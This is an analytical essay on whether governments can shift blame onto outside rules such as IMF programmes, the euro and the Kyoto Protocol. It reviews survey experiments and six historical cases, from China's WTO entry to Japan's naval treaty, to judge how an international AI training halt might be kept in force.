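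Dreher's result is consistent with voters forgiving a government in hard times. Williams's result suggests that forgiveness has little to do with survival, since the leaders who lasted longest were those who least needed an excuse. In both studies, the governments that signed chose to do so, usually because they were in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the trouble. Leaders who survived may also have done so because of the loan.

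### Testing the excuse directly

Researchers can avoid that problem by deciding at random who hears the excuse. Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, did this with 1,946 Kenyans in December 2023 and January 2024, when Kenya was under an IMF programme and opposition supporters had protested violently against austerity. Each person read one of three invented newspaper articles. The first announced new economic reforms. The second described them as IMF demands that the government had little choice but to accept. The third added that the opposition blamed the government.

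The article blaming the IMF raised support for President William Ruto by 7 to 10 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move the median person to about the 53rd or 54th percentile of support. When the article also mentioned the opposition's reply, the gain fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

Readers of the IMF article blamed the IMF more, but they did not blame Ruto any less when they rated his responsibility from 0 to 10. When they had to name one main culprit, however, they were 12 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose Ruto. Abouharb and colleagues conclude that the IMF can attract more blame without the president attracting less.

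That is a problem for the idea that cover shifts a share of the blame, because that share, c, was close to 0 on the 0-to-10 ratings. The willing but weak leader in the earlier table complied when c was 0.5, but is exactly undecided at 0.1 and leaves at 0.

The Kenyan experiment may understate how well a determined government could persuade the public, because each participant read only one article, once. Abouharb and colleagues also recruited only through Facebook and in English, which left out many Kenyans. Ruto had come to support reform by then, so a leader with a record of opposing it might be easier to believe.

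The excuse did no better in Pakistan. In *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) tested two government tactics there in June 2023, blaming the IMF outright and keeping quiet in the hope that others would blame it. Neither tactic shifted responsibility to the IMF, even though they had picked Pakistan as a typical case for scapegoating.

An outside rule might still make the policy itself less unpopular. Pinto, Rickard and Vreeland (2025), in *How the IMF Influences Public Opinion towards Policy Reform*, surveyed 3,649 people in Argentina, Mexico and Spain twice, a few weeks apart. In the second round they told some of them that the IMF had required a set of spending cuts. Opposition fell by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. They then combined their results with an earlier experiment by Evelyne Hübscher,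 Thomas Sattler and Markus Wagner, who had also told people about the emergency loan that depended on the cuts. The table gives the change in opposition in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less opposition.

| Country | Told about the loan? | Change in opposition | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No | −0.034 | −0.171 to 0.103 |
| Mexico | No | −0.029 | −0.168 to 0.109 |
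| Spain | No | −0.066 | −0.175 to 0.043 |
| Spain | Yes | −0.150 | −0.243 to −0.057 |
| Ireland | Yes | −0.222 | −0.314 to −0.129 |
| Portugal | Yes | −0.094 | −0.192 to 0.004 |
| Greece | Yes | 0.016 | −0.072 to 0.104 |
| Combined | | −0.087 | −0.151 to −0.023 |

The combined effect is small, and only two of the seven estimates are clearly different from zero. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the mention of a loan explains the larger effect in the second Spanish experiment. People may accept cuts more readily when they know what the country gets in return. If so, a leader defending an AI halt would do better to say that China is stopping too than to say that the treaty requires it.

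Pinto and colleagues also think governments may gain more by citing the IMF's approval than by blaming it, because approval suggests that the cuts are necessary. Jeong (2025), in *IMF as Signal*, adds a reason to believe such a message. In his model, the opposition does not know how costly reform is, and a government reveals this by accepting extra burdens from an IMF programme. By the same logic, a president would be easier to believe about the danger if their own donors lost money in a halt. Such a message lowers the total blame B but does not change c, because the leader is openly defending the decision.

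### What leaders say after signing

Leaders seem to know the excuse is weak. For *Perfect Scapegoats?*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024) collected 3,349 speeches by heads of government in seven countries during nine large IMF programmes between 1997 and 2023. They coded 824 statements about the Fund as blaming it, defending it or neutral. Most were neutral, and the leaders defended the Fund more often than they blamed it.

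Governments that had signed the programme blamed the IMF in 8 percent of their statements, compared with 26 percent for governments that had not. Left-wing governments were less favourable to the Fund than others, and blame became more common the longer a programme ran. Governments with larger debts and larger loans were more likely to defend it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which blaming the Fund pleases angry voters but makes a leader look like an unreliable partner and stirs up opposition to reforms the government still has to carry out.

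A leader who negotiated an AI halt rule would be in the same position as the governments that signed the loan programmes. Having told the country that the rule was wise, the leader could hardly complain about it six months later. A successor who privately favoured the halt would have a much better excuse, since somebody else had signed. But the loan programmes were all large and in countries at risk of default, where a quarrel with the lender could be ruinous. A rich country in an AI halt would have more room to complain.

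### Who gets the blame in the European Union

EU governments make many decisions together in Brussels and then carry them out at home, so a national leader has frequent chances to blame somebody else. Sara Hobolt and James Tilley used a survey in all 27 member states to study whom citizens hold responsible in five policy areas. They report in *Who's in charge?* that people's answers partly matched which level of government really had the power, but that their feelings about the EU mattered more. They reach a similar conclusion about prior attitudes in their book *Blaming Europe?*

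If this holds for AI, the people most willing to believe "the treaty made me do it" will be those who already dislike treaties, and they will also be the most likely to want to leave. A leader who persuades them gains some protection but has to explain why the country is still a member.

Voters also need to hear the excuse from someone they trust. In an experiment, Hobolt and Tilley (2013) found that British voters changed their views about responsibility only in response to information from their own government, and ignored EU officials whatever they thought of the EU. An announcement from an international technical body that an AI model had met the trigger might persuade few people until their own president repeated it. But Britain was an unusually sceptical EU member, and an outside body with a scientific reputation might do better.

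Even voters who blame Brussels have trouble acting on it because, as Hobolt and Tilley point out in *While voters might blame the EU for policy failures*, there is no clear European government to vote out. Voters could not vote out the council that ran a halt rule either. Angry voters could punish their own leader or support a candidate who promised to withdraw.

Whether people accept a government's excuse also depends on who carries out the policy. In *Multilevel blame games* (2020), Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl studied disputes over EU border control, asylum, and the welfare rights of EU citizens living in another member state. They argue that politicians always prefer to blame the other level of government, but that their chances of succeeding depend on which level made the policy and which implements it. In an American halt, an American agency would issue the orders and fines, so much of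 the blame would probably stay in Washington. A clause that bans large runs automatically, with no agency order, removes one visible domestic decision.

Governments may also decide that silence is safer than blaming the treaty. Heinkelmann-Wild, Kriegmair and Rittberger (2020), in *How European integration affects blame games in national politics*, explain that a government that blames Brussels invites people to ask who took part in the decision. The question would be even more awkward after a halt, because the government would have signed the treaty in public.

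Giving a decision to an outside body can even increase a government's loss of support. In *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) presented 1,724 Germans with hypothetical scenarios whose features varied at random. A taxpayer-funded bank bailout cut support for the governing parties by 12 to 18 percent, and the loss was larger when the EU dominated bank supervision. They concede that Germany was an unlikely place to find successful blame-shifting, but the effect was still the opposite of what a government seeking political cover would need.

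### Delegation in the laboratory

The best evidence that people accept the excuse comes from small groups playing for money. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one player could choose an equal split among four people, choose a split that favoured that player and a partner at the expense of the other two, or leave the choice to the partner. One of the two players outside the partnership could then pay to take money away from the others. When the partner chose the unequal split, the losers mostly punished the partner and spared the player who had delegated. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

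Bartling and Fischbacher measure a person's responsibility by how much that person's choice raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leader signs the rule and raises the chance of a halt during the next ten years from 5 to 30 percent. An independent laboratory later reports that a model has met the trigger, which raises the chance from 30 to 100 percent. By this measure the laboratory bears more responsibility than the leader, because its report added 70 percentage points and the leader's signature added 25.

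If a leader can withdraw from the agreement overnight without penalty, staying in is a new choice that raises the chance of a halt from 0 to 100 percent, and the leader is responsible for all of that increase. Making withdrawal harder would therefore make the excuse more believable as well as keep the leader in, which could help a leader who wants cover.

In these laboratory games, however, everyone saw each step, and the losers could punish the player to whom the decision was delegated. Americans angry at an international body cannot vote it out or take its money. Politicians also have opponents who can blame them for delegating, and nobody in the games played that role.

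### Whether people mind a broken promise

A halt rule can also bind a leader if voters dislike leaders who break agreements. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) tested this with an experiment on trade policy. He found that people who already held views about trade judged the leader by the policy and cared little about the broken agreement, while the strong disapproval came from people who had no views on trade.

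Investors in AI labs, construction unions and activists against superintelligence would mostly judge a withdrawal from the treaty by whether they wanted the halt. The treaty would matter to people who were undecided about the halt, and there will be fewer of them if AI becomes a campaign issue. Treaty designers should therefore not expect voters to do much to punish a government for withdrawing once a halt has become controversial.

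*International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports a more encouraging result. Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in experimental scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement, even though the agreement's targets are voluntary. This fits Chaudoin's result if a commitment persuades people mainly while they are forming an opinion. But many Americans already had strong opinions about climate change, which makes that explanation harder to accept.

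### When the foreign origin causes backlash

A public backlash against the outside rule would take away a leader's excuse and add to the blame. Schlipphak and Treib, in *Playing the Blame Game on Brussels* (2017), describe how such a backlash can arise when the EU intervenes against a member government for breaching the EU's core values. The government calls the intervention illegitimate interference and presents itself as the only protection against an outside threat. Support then rises for the politicians the EU meant to weaken.

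Foreign criticism does not always backfire. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz report experiments on national samples of Americans in which foreign criticism over the Paris Agreement increased support for complying with it. Criticism from adversaries was not significantly less effective than criticism from allies, contrary to Putnam's expectation that people resent pressure more when it comes from an adversary. Democrats responded to the criticism far more than Republicans did. Pinto and colleagues found no sign that IMF involvement made spending cuts significantly more unpopular.

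Much of this may be because in Schlipphak and Treib's account a national government leads the resistance, while the people in the surveys heard of a foreign demand without anyone campaigning against it. A president who signed a halt rule would not campaign against it, but rivals would. In Kenya, mentioning the opposition's view removed almost half the benefit of the excuse. An American opponent could easily claim that Beijing now decides what American companies may build.

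The Paris experiments are also an easier test of the excuse than an AI halt would be. Few people expect China to gain a military advantage from American emission cuts, but many Americans would expect it to cheat on an AI halt. The halt's designers could reduce this suspicion by requiring an American laboratory as well as a foreign one to confirm that the trigger has been met, and by publishing reports from American inspectors in China before any Chinese inspector enters a data centre in Texas. It would also help if each country announced the halt as its own law, which Beijing might prefer anyway, but this would weaken the leader's claim to have had no choice.

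### What voters already think about AI

Two polls suggest that American voters might not need much of an excuse. In the AP-NORC poll, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which about 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. A leader who halts training with that much support would face less blame from voters than an IMF borrower who raises fuel prices.

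Both polls measure opinion before anyone has lost money because of a halt. About 58 percent of American households owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds, so a fall in AI stocks would hurt many people who say AI is moving too fast. People who support slower development might also reject a treaty with China, and the polls do not show whom they would blame for a smaller pension.

None of the experiments on blame involved AI, so their numbers apply only roughly to an AI halt. A direct test would tell half the participants that the president had ordered a halt and the other half that a treaty had required it. Some people in each half would also read an opponent's reply, and everyone would learn that share prices had fallen by a stated amount. The difference in how the two halves rated the president would be an estimate of how much the treaty protected the president from blame. Repeating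 the test with China named as a co-author of the treaty would measure backlash against China's involvement.

### Investors

Investors are harder to persuade than the public that a leader had no choice, because they can read the withdrawal clause or pay lawyers to read it. They also have less reason to care whether the leader had a choice, since their losses depend on how long the halt lasts and who else has to stop.

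In the earlier example, future models accounted for 70 percent of a company's value, and a year-long halt that stopped everyone cut the company's total value by 7.5 percent. If a foreign rival instead kept training and permanently took a fifth of that future business, the loss would rise to 20 percent. Proof that the rival had stopped would therefore be worth 12.5 percent of the company to its shareholders, who would gain nothing from a convincing speech about who was to blame. The firms that asked for limits covering their competitors share this interest.

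The excuse can even make investors harder to handle. IMF borrowers reassure investors by showing that they will carry out a programme, and investors react badly when such a government loses public support, especially in the early years. AI investors would instead want the government to abandon the halt, because they would profit if it ended. A president who tells voters "I would end this if I could" also tells investors that lobbying might work. If ending a halt were worth $20 billion to the industry, a $500 million campaign would break even if it raised the chance of an early end by 2.5 percentage points. Heads of government cannot easily tell voters and investors different things, since both follow their speeches.

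Investors also differ in how a halt would affect them. A fund that owns shares in every large American laboratory does not care which of them wins a customer, but it does care about losing customers to Chinese competitors. A fund that holds one young company with debts and idle chips cannot wait long, even if every rival stops. Owners of software firms threatened by stronger models might quietly welcome a halt.

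The condition for staying can take account of this by splitting blame into a part from voters and a part from investors and firms, each with its own cover:

(1 − c_v)B_v + (1 − c_i)B_i < E + V.

Suppose voters account for 4 of the 10 points of blame, with cover of 0.3, and investors and firms account for 6, with cover of 0. The left side is then 2.8 + 6 = 8.8, so the willing but weak leader, with E + V = 9, only just stays. If inspectors proved that China had stopped and investors' blame fell from 6 to 4, the left side would drop to 6.8. For the excuse alone to achieve this, voters' cover would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.8, and none of the survey experiments found an effect close to that size.

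## Six cases of governments bound by outside rules

Surveys suggest that governments can shift little blame onto an outside rule, yet some have signed rules that hurt powerful groups at home and kept them for years. China did so to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Italy did so to adopt the euro. Britain, Canada, Japan and the whaling countries also accepted outside limits, but later left them or found ways around them. The useful questions in each case are what the leader wanted, which groups resisted, what the rule demanded, and what the government did once obeying became painful.

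### China and the WTO

China applied in 1986 to rejoin the WTO's predecessor and became a WTO member on 11 December 2001. For most of that time, ministries haggled over the terms while the top leaders stayed out. Zhu Rongji, who became premier in March 1998, was at first more interested in the state-owned firms than in membership. As a group, these firms had begun to lose money in 1996, and they took about 70 percent of the state banks' lending. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 showed how loss-making firms and bad loans could damage an economy, and the reformers began to see membership as a way to overcome opposition to restructuring. Drawing on interviews with Chinese officials, Feng explains in *The Politics of China’s Accession to the World Trade Organization* that once China had a date for entry, Zhu could argue that WTO rules and foreign competition, "not his own preferences", were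 driving the reform.

The industrial ministries and the large state firms resisted, as did Li Peng, Zhu's predecessor as premier, who now headed the legislature. Fewsmith writes in *The Political and Social Implications of China’s Accession to the WTO* that Li supported the bureaucracies of the old planned economy and relied on their support. Zhu had already weakened these bureaucracies in 1998, when he cut the number of ministries from 40 to 29 and put the industrial ones under a commission he controlled. Feng found little evidence that Zhu did this to help China join the WTO, but it left fewer ministries able to obstruct the talks.

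In April 1999 Zhu went to Washington with an offer to lower tariffs and open agriculture, banking, insurance and telecommunications to foreign firms. Bill Clinton refused to sign because he feared Congress would reject the deal. American officials then published the Chinese concessions on a website, partly to stop Beijing from going back on them. Chinese ministries and companies could now see what they stood to lose, and six ministries and an industrial bureau reportedly demanded to know who had approved the offer. On 8 May NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Internet users called Zhu a traitor, and by August he had offered to resign three times. The National Bureau of Asian Research notes that nationalists also accused President Jiang Zemin of "selling out the country".

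The excuse of foreign pressure failed when Zhu most needed it, because his critics' main charge became that the demand came from abroad. He survived because Jiang rejected his resignations and took charge of the talks. The leadership also controlled what people read. A Beijing newspaper rejected a professor's article on protecting telecommunications firms, on orders "from above". On 9 November the Politburo's Standing Committee reportedly voted six to one to accept the American terms, with Li opposed, and the two governments signed on 15 November. A president defending an AI halt could not silence the opposition, and foreign negotiators could hurt that president just as badly by publishing a draft too early.

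China joined the WTO on stiffer terms than any other new member has accepted, according to Tan's *How the WTO Changed China* (2021). It cut tariffs, let private firms trade abroad, and reviewed more than 21,000 technical standards, abolishing about 1,400 and revising over 9,000. It met most of its commitments within a few years. The state sector's share of jobs fell from 40 percent in 2001 to 20 percent in 2008.

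Much of that decline may have had little to do with the WTO. Fewsmith reports that state firms employed 112 million people in 1996 and 86 million in 2000, before China joined. Batson (2020), in *Zhu Rongji nostalgia and Li Peng’s legacy*, uses a narrower count, which fell from 77 million in 1995 to 42 million in 2003, and also dates the start of the downsizing to around 1995. Membership could still have kept the cuts going, since Feng says restructuring slowed in late 1998 when conservatives attacked it. Much of the rest of Zhu's programme had stalled by late 2000, and Zweig, in *China’s Stalled “Fifth Wave”*, counts entry to the WTO among Zhu's few successes.

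The reforms lost momentum after 2003, when Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao took over. Tan argues that the new leaders shared most of their predecessors' views but could not discipline the bureaucracy. Wen reportedly hoped to abolish up to seven ministries but abolished only one. She adds that meeting the WTO terms on schedule removed the urgency, because reformers could no longer point to a deadline. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government channelled a $580 billion stimulus largely through state firms and local governments, and state firms' assets doubled to more than 25 trillion yuan by 2012.

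American officials call this backsliding. By then China's last key commitments had fallen due, on 11 December 2006, according to the US Trade Representative's (USTR) annual review, *2011 Report To Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2011). But in a later edition, as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, USTR blames most of the harm on China's state-led economy and only a small part on broken rules. So even American officials concede that China could follow most of the text of its commitments while moving away from their purpose. Since 2023 China has answered with its own reports accusing the United States of violations (Monicken, 2024).

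### Italy and the road to the euro

Italians call this strategy the *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'* (Dyson and Featherstone, 1996) examines how Italy negotiated the Maastricht Treaty's plan for a single currency. A small group of technocrats did most of the negotiating, with limited involvement from ministers. They wanted to keep Italy at the centre of European integration and to reduce Germany's power over monetary policy. They also believed that Italy needed economic discipline and that it would have to come from outside.

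Economists had already worked out why a government might gain from being bound by outside rules. From 1979, the European Monetary System (EMS) limited how far its members' currencies could move against each other, with occasional agreed changes called realignments. Between realignments, countries with high inflation lost export sales because their prices rose and their currencies did not fall to match. Giavazzi and Pagano (1988), in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*, asked why such a country would accept these limits.

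Their answer starts from a temptation. A government can raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster than workers expected when they settled their wages. Workers learn to expect this and ask for more, so the country gets high inflation and no extra output. Let *c* be the strength of the temptation and *a* the government's dislike of inflation. Outside the EMS, inflation settles at *c/a*. Inside it, each extra point of inflation also costs exporters sales from then on. Let *p* be the present value of that penalty. If realignments never come, inflation settles at

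(*c* − *p*)/*a*.

With invented numbers, *a* = 1, *c* = 10 and *p* = 4, inflation is 10 percent outside and 6 percent inside. The government's yearly loss from inflation, which is *a* times inflation squared, divided by two, falls from 50 to 18. The penalty from lost competitiveness is *p* times inflation, or 24 a year. The total loss inside is therefore 42, which is 8 less than outside. The government gains because workers know about the penalty and stop expecting the higher inflation.

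A country that kept losing competitiveness would eventually run out of foreign reserves, so Giavazzi and Pagano add realignments large enough to let it stay permanently. The country then gains only if two conditions hold. The government must have no influence over the size of the realignments, because otherwise it could inflate and rely on them to undo the damage. The temptation must also be large compared with the penalty, since a government with *c* below half of *p* does better outside. In a halt rule, exemptions would correspond to realignments.

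The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, required countries that wanted the euro to have a budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of national income and a public debt below 60 percent or falling towards it at a satisfactory pace. Italy's deficit was about 10 percent. That September the lira fell out of the EMS, and Giuliano Amato's government responded with spending cuts and tax rises worth around 93 trillion lire.

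Trade unions and pensioners resisted most. In November 1994 roughly a million people marched in Rome against Silvio Berlusconi's pension cuts, and his government fell the next month. His successor, Lamberto Dini, passed a gentler pension reform that the unions had agreed to. Romano Prodi, elected in 1996, then imposed a one-off "tax for Europe" and promised to refund 60 percent of it. The deficit fell to 2.7 percent in 1997, and in May 1998 European leaders admitted Italy to the euro, although its debt was still about twice the limit.

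Public opinion helped the Italian strategy. Notermans and Piattoni explain in *Two Decades of Italian Euro-Membership* that Italians supported European integration partly because they distrusted their own politicians and hoped that Europe would save the country. The politicians wanted the constraint because they thought the country ungovernable. Few Americans trust China the way Italians trusted Europe. An essay in American Affairs criticizes the strategy as the Italian elite's way of dealing with a militant labour movement that it could not defeat at home.

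Italy also seemed likely to lose by staying out. France and Germany would have adopted the euro without it, and investors rewarded progress toward joining. The extra interest that Italy paid on ten-year bonds, compared with Germany, fell from more than five percentage points in 1995 to under half a point by early 1998, which itself cut the deficit. *Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?* (1988) argues that exchange rate targets were credible under the earlier currency system because other European institutions depended on stable rates, and that countries without such institutions could not expect the same result.

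Italy's budget discipline weakened once it had secured a place in the euro. In October 1998, five months after the decision on the euro, Prodi lost a confidence vote by 313 to 312. Italy's budget surplus before interest payments fell from more than 6 percent of national income in 1997 to almost nothing by 2005. The Stability and Growth Pact still applied, but breaking it no longer meant exclusion from the euro. *Italy and the Fiscal Compact* recounts how scholars have applied the same external-constraint argument to Italy's later acceptance of a stricter European budget treaty.

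### Britain in the exchange rate mechanism

Giavazzi and Pagano quote *The Economist*, which wrote in 1985 that it "would be a blessing" if Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, took over British monetary policy. Britain joined the exchange rate mechanism, the part of the EMS that fixed the currencies' limits, on 8 October 1990. Margaret Thatcher had resisted for years before her chancellor, John Major, persuaded her. Inflation was close to 11 percent, and Major wanted a commitment to lowering it that markets would believe. The government promised to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks, which meant never letting it fall below about 2.78.

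Germany was then borrowing heavily to pay for reunification, and the Bundesbank raised interest rates to hold down German inflation. Britain was in recession and needed lower rates, but a cut would have driven down the pound. Homeowners suffered most, because British mortgage payments generally rose and fell with short-term rates. Exporters and a growing group of Conservative members of parliament also wanted to leave the European Exchange Rate Mechanism.

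France and Italy had long used exchange controls, which stop investors from moving money abroad. Giavazzi and Pagano explain that without such controls, short-term interest rates must jump whenever investors expect a devaluation. Between 1980 and 1984, French controls cut the standard deviation of three-month rates from 5.2 to 0.5. Britain had abolished its controls in 1979. On 16 September 1992, the British government raised its main interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced 15 percent for the next day, while the Bank of England spent billions buying pounds. Investors kept selling, and that evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, suspended Britain's membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The Treasury later estimated the loss at £3.3 billion.

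Major had chosen the rule, and he defended it until the reserves were running out. This was closer to involuntary defection than to a change of heart, although he had decided against raising interest rates earlier. Ministers blamed the Bundesbank, whose president had reportedly suggested that other currencies might need to devalue, but voters blamed the Conservatives, who lost their reputation for managing the economy and then lost the 1997 election.

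When Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, its treaty partners imposed no penalty, interest rates fell, and the economy recovered. Giavazzi and Pagano's model had ruled out surprise exits because they thought a government would be unlikely to manage one, but Britain left in a day. Currency markets can't force a government out of an AI halt overnight, though credible news of a secret foreign training run might do so almost as fast.

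### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, on 17 December 2002, a week after the House of Commons approved it by 195 votes to 77. Jean Chrétien, the Liberal prime minister, had promised to cut average greenhouse gas emissions over 2008 to 2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. The oil industry and the province of Alberta, where most of it operates, fought ratification. The United States had abandoned the protocol in 2001 and China had no target, so Canadian firms faced a cost that their main competitors did not.

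Neither Chrétien nor his Liberal successor, Paul Martin, passed measures anywhere near strong enough to meet the target. Stephen Harper, who had once called Kyoto a "socialist scheme", became prime minister in 2006 and said that Canada could not meet its target. Opposition parties, which together had more seats than his party, passed a law in 2007 that required the government to produce a compliance plan. The government produced a document in which it openly planned to miss the target. An environmental group sued, and the Federal Court held in 2008 that the question was for parliament, not judges.

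By 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said staying would mean buying C$14 billion of emission credits, or about C$1,600 per family. The protocol allowed any party to leave on one year's notice, and Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before its target period ended. Parliament, where Harper now had a majority, repealed the 2007 law that year.

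Under the Kyoto Protocol, the penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, and a country that had left did not have to make it. So Canada quietly breached the agreement for years and left only when staying would have cost it money. Drafters of a halt rule could prevent this by holding a departing government responsible for what it did before its withdrawal took effect.

### The whaling moratorium

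The ban on commercial whaling is the closest parallel to an AI halt, because it stops a whole industry rather than slowing it. The International Whaling Commission, set up by a 1946 convention, voted for the ban on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The ban needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and it got 78 percent. Catch limits fell to zero from the 1985–86 season. Many of the governments in favour had no whaling industry, and several had joined the commission only in the previous few years.

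Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a rule within 90 days is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object. None of these governments wanted to halt whaling, so none needed an outside rule as an excuse. The industry was tiny, but whalers lived in coastal districts whose representatives cared about little else, and politicians could present the ban as foreign interference with a national custom.

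American pressure worked on Japan for a time. US law allowed the government to halve any country's fishing quota in American waters if it undermined the commission, and Japanese fleets earned far more from that fishing than from whaling. In 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988 in return for avoiding the penalty. Conservation groups sued to have the penalty imposed anyway, but the US Supreme Court sided with the government in 1986 by five votes to four. The threat lost its force because the United States gave the fish to its own fleet, leaving Japan with no quota by 1988.

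Japan meanwhile used a clause in the convention that let governments license whaling for scientific research. From 1987 it sent its fleet to the Antarctic under that clause and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme then running was not for scientific research, and Japan continued with a smaller one. In September 2018 it proposed that the commission allow commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial hunting the next day, only in its own waters. It could no longer hunt in the Antarctic because the research clause covered only members.

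Norway paused commercial whaling after 1987 and resumed it in 1993 under its objection to the ban, which makes the hunt legal. The Clinton administration found that Norway was undermining the International Whaling Commission but imposed no sanctions. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and came back in 2002, with a reservation against the ban that the commission accepted by one vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

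The ban still did most of what it was meant to do. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year at the start of the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 1990. Better evidence of the whalers' conduct might have brought a ban earlier. Soviet fleets concealed nearly 180,000 kills between 1948 and 1979, which Russian biologists revealed only in the 1990s. The worst of the deception declined after the whaling nations began placing international observers on one another's ships in 1972.

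Exemptions for safety work in an AI halt could be misused as the research clause was. As the 1982 vote showed, a majority of countries with no industry of their own can also pass a halt that the few countries able to break it never accepted.

### Japan and the London Naval Treaty

Hamaguchi Osachi, Japan's prime minister from July 1929, wanted naval limits for domestic reasons. He had promised to cut spending, and he returned the yen to the gold standard in January 1930. The Navy General Staff wanted Japan to have 70 percent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, the largest warships that the 1922 Washington treaty had left without a limit on numbers. At the London conference, the Americans would allow Japan only 108,400 tons against their own 180,000, or 60 percent. But they agreed to delay some of their ships so that the actual ratio would stay near 70 percent until the London treaty expired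 at the end of 1936.

Hamaguchi's party had won 273 of 466 seats in the lower house in February, and on 1 April his cabinet accepted the terms of the 1930 London Naval Treaty over the objections of Kato Kanji, the chief of the Navy General Staff. Japan signed on 22 April. Opponents argued that the size of the fleet fell under the emperor's right of supreme command, so civilians had no authority to set it. Kato resigned in June. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, resisted the treaty all summer and approved it on 1 October. To calm the navy, the government promised it about 374 million yen for ships and aircraft that the treaty did not limit.

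Hamaguchi defended the treaty as his own policy and did not blame it on foreign governments. He had a popular mandate, the emperor's sympathy and a legislative majority. On 14 November 1930 a nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August. On 15 May 1932 naval officers murdered Inukai Tsuyoshi, a later prime minister, even though Inukai had led the attack on the treaty in parliament. The navy forced its pro-treaty admirals into retirement in 1933 and 1934. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks to replace the London treaty.

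The British and the Americans had kept to the naval limits, and warships were hard to hide, but this did not help Japanese moderates because their opponents objected to the ratio itself. In 1934 Congress authorised the United States to build up to its allowance, which brought the postponed 60 percent ratio closer. An AI halt could provoke the same objection if it froze one country's lead, even if every country obeyed it. Chinese officials might see a limit that left American models six months ahead much as Japan's Navy General Staff saw the naval ratio.

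### What the cases have in common

| Case | Leader under strain | Who lost | Did rivals comply? | Exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, WTO | Willing; successors less able to deliver | State firms and ministries | Mostly; they were already members | Costly: loss of secure access to markets | Kept the text, later changed direction |
| Italy, euro | Willing | Taxpayers, pensioners, workers | Mostly, and in public figures | Costly: no euro | Kept until admission |
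| Britain, exchange rate | Willing | Homeowners, exporters | Yes, but German policy made the strain worse | Cheap: one evening | Left after 23 months |
| Canada, Kyoto | Hostile | Oil producers | No, the main competitor was outside | Cheap: a year's notice | Ignored, then left |
| Whaling ban | Hostile | A few coastal districts | Partly; Norway could hunt legally | Free for Norway; costly for Japan until 1988 | Bent, then left |
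| Japan, naval limits | Willing in 1930, hostile by 1934 | The navy | Yes, and ships were easy to count | Cheap: two years' notice | Ratified, then left |

Governments accepted the pain only under a willing leader, but having one did not guarantee that the commitment would last. Zhu, Prodi, Major and Hamaguchi all wanted their rules, but Major lost his within two years of becoming prime minister, and Hamaguchi's lasted only five years after his death. Schmidt had an easier task at Bonn because he needed to win only once. A change of leader was decisive in Canada and Japan, and in China it weakened the reforms without ending the country's membership.

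Concentrated losses mattered less than the theory of lobbying predicts. State firms and their ministries had a great deal to lose from the WTO, and Zhu beat them. British homeowners were barely organised, yet their mortgage payments did more than any lobby to make high interest rates unbearable. The difference between the groups was their access to a veto. Zhu had reorganised the ministries before the fight began, while the Japanese navy kept control over its own promotions and its officers kept their guns. AI firms have no such powers, but they may have something close in a country whose army depends on their models.

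Visible compliance by rivals seems to have helped, but it was far from sufficient. Its absence gave Canadian opponents their best argument, yet rivals' compliance protected nobody in Tokyo. Whaling governments could point to the Norwegian hunt and ask why they should be stricter. The Montreal Protocol avoided that problem by restricting trade with countries outside it, and none of the four rules that governments left or bent had a comparable measure.

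How much a government would lose by leaving best matches the results. China would have lost access to export markets, and Italy would have lost cheap borrowing and a seat at the centre of Europe, benefits they wanted every year. Britain, Canada and Japan's navy lost little at the time by leaving, and Japan more or less obeyed the whaling ban, but only while the United States had fish to withhold. The rules that bound China and Italy also had less effect once the benefits were secure. China's reforms slowed after it completed its entry commitments, and Italy spent its surplus after it adopted the euro. A benefit that a government can keep once it has received it, such as a one-time delivery of chips, would lose its effect in the same way, and a supply that the other members renew each year would stay effective for longer.

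### How little six cases can prove

Six cases cannot show that exit cost was why governments kept their rules. The two governments that kept them were also the only two applying to join something, so the effect of exit cost cannot be separated from the effect of hoping for admission. Italy might have cut its deficit without the treaty, since bond investors were also demanding cuts, and China might have shrunk its state firms without the WTO, since it had already started doing so.

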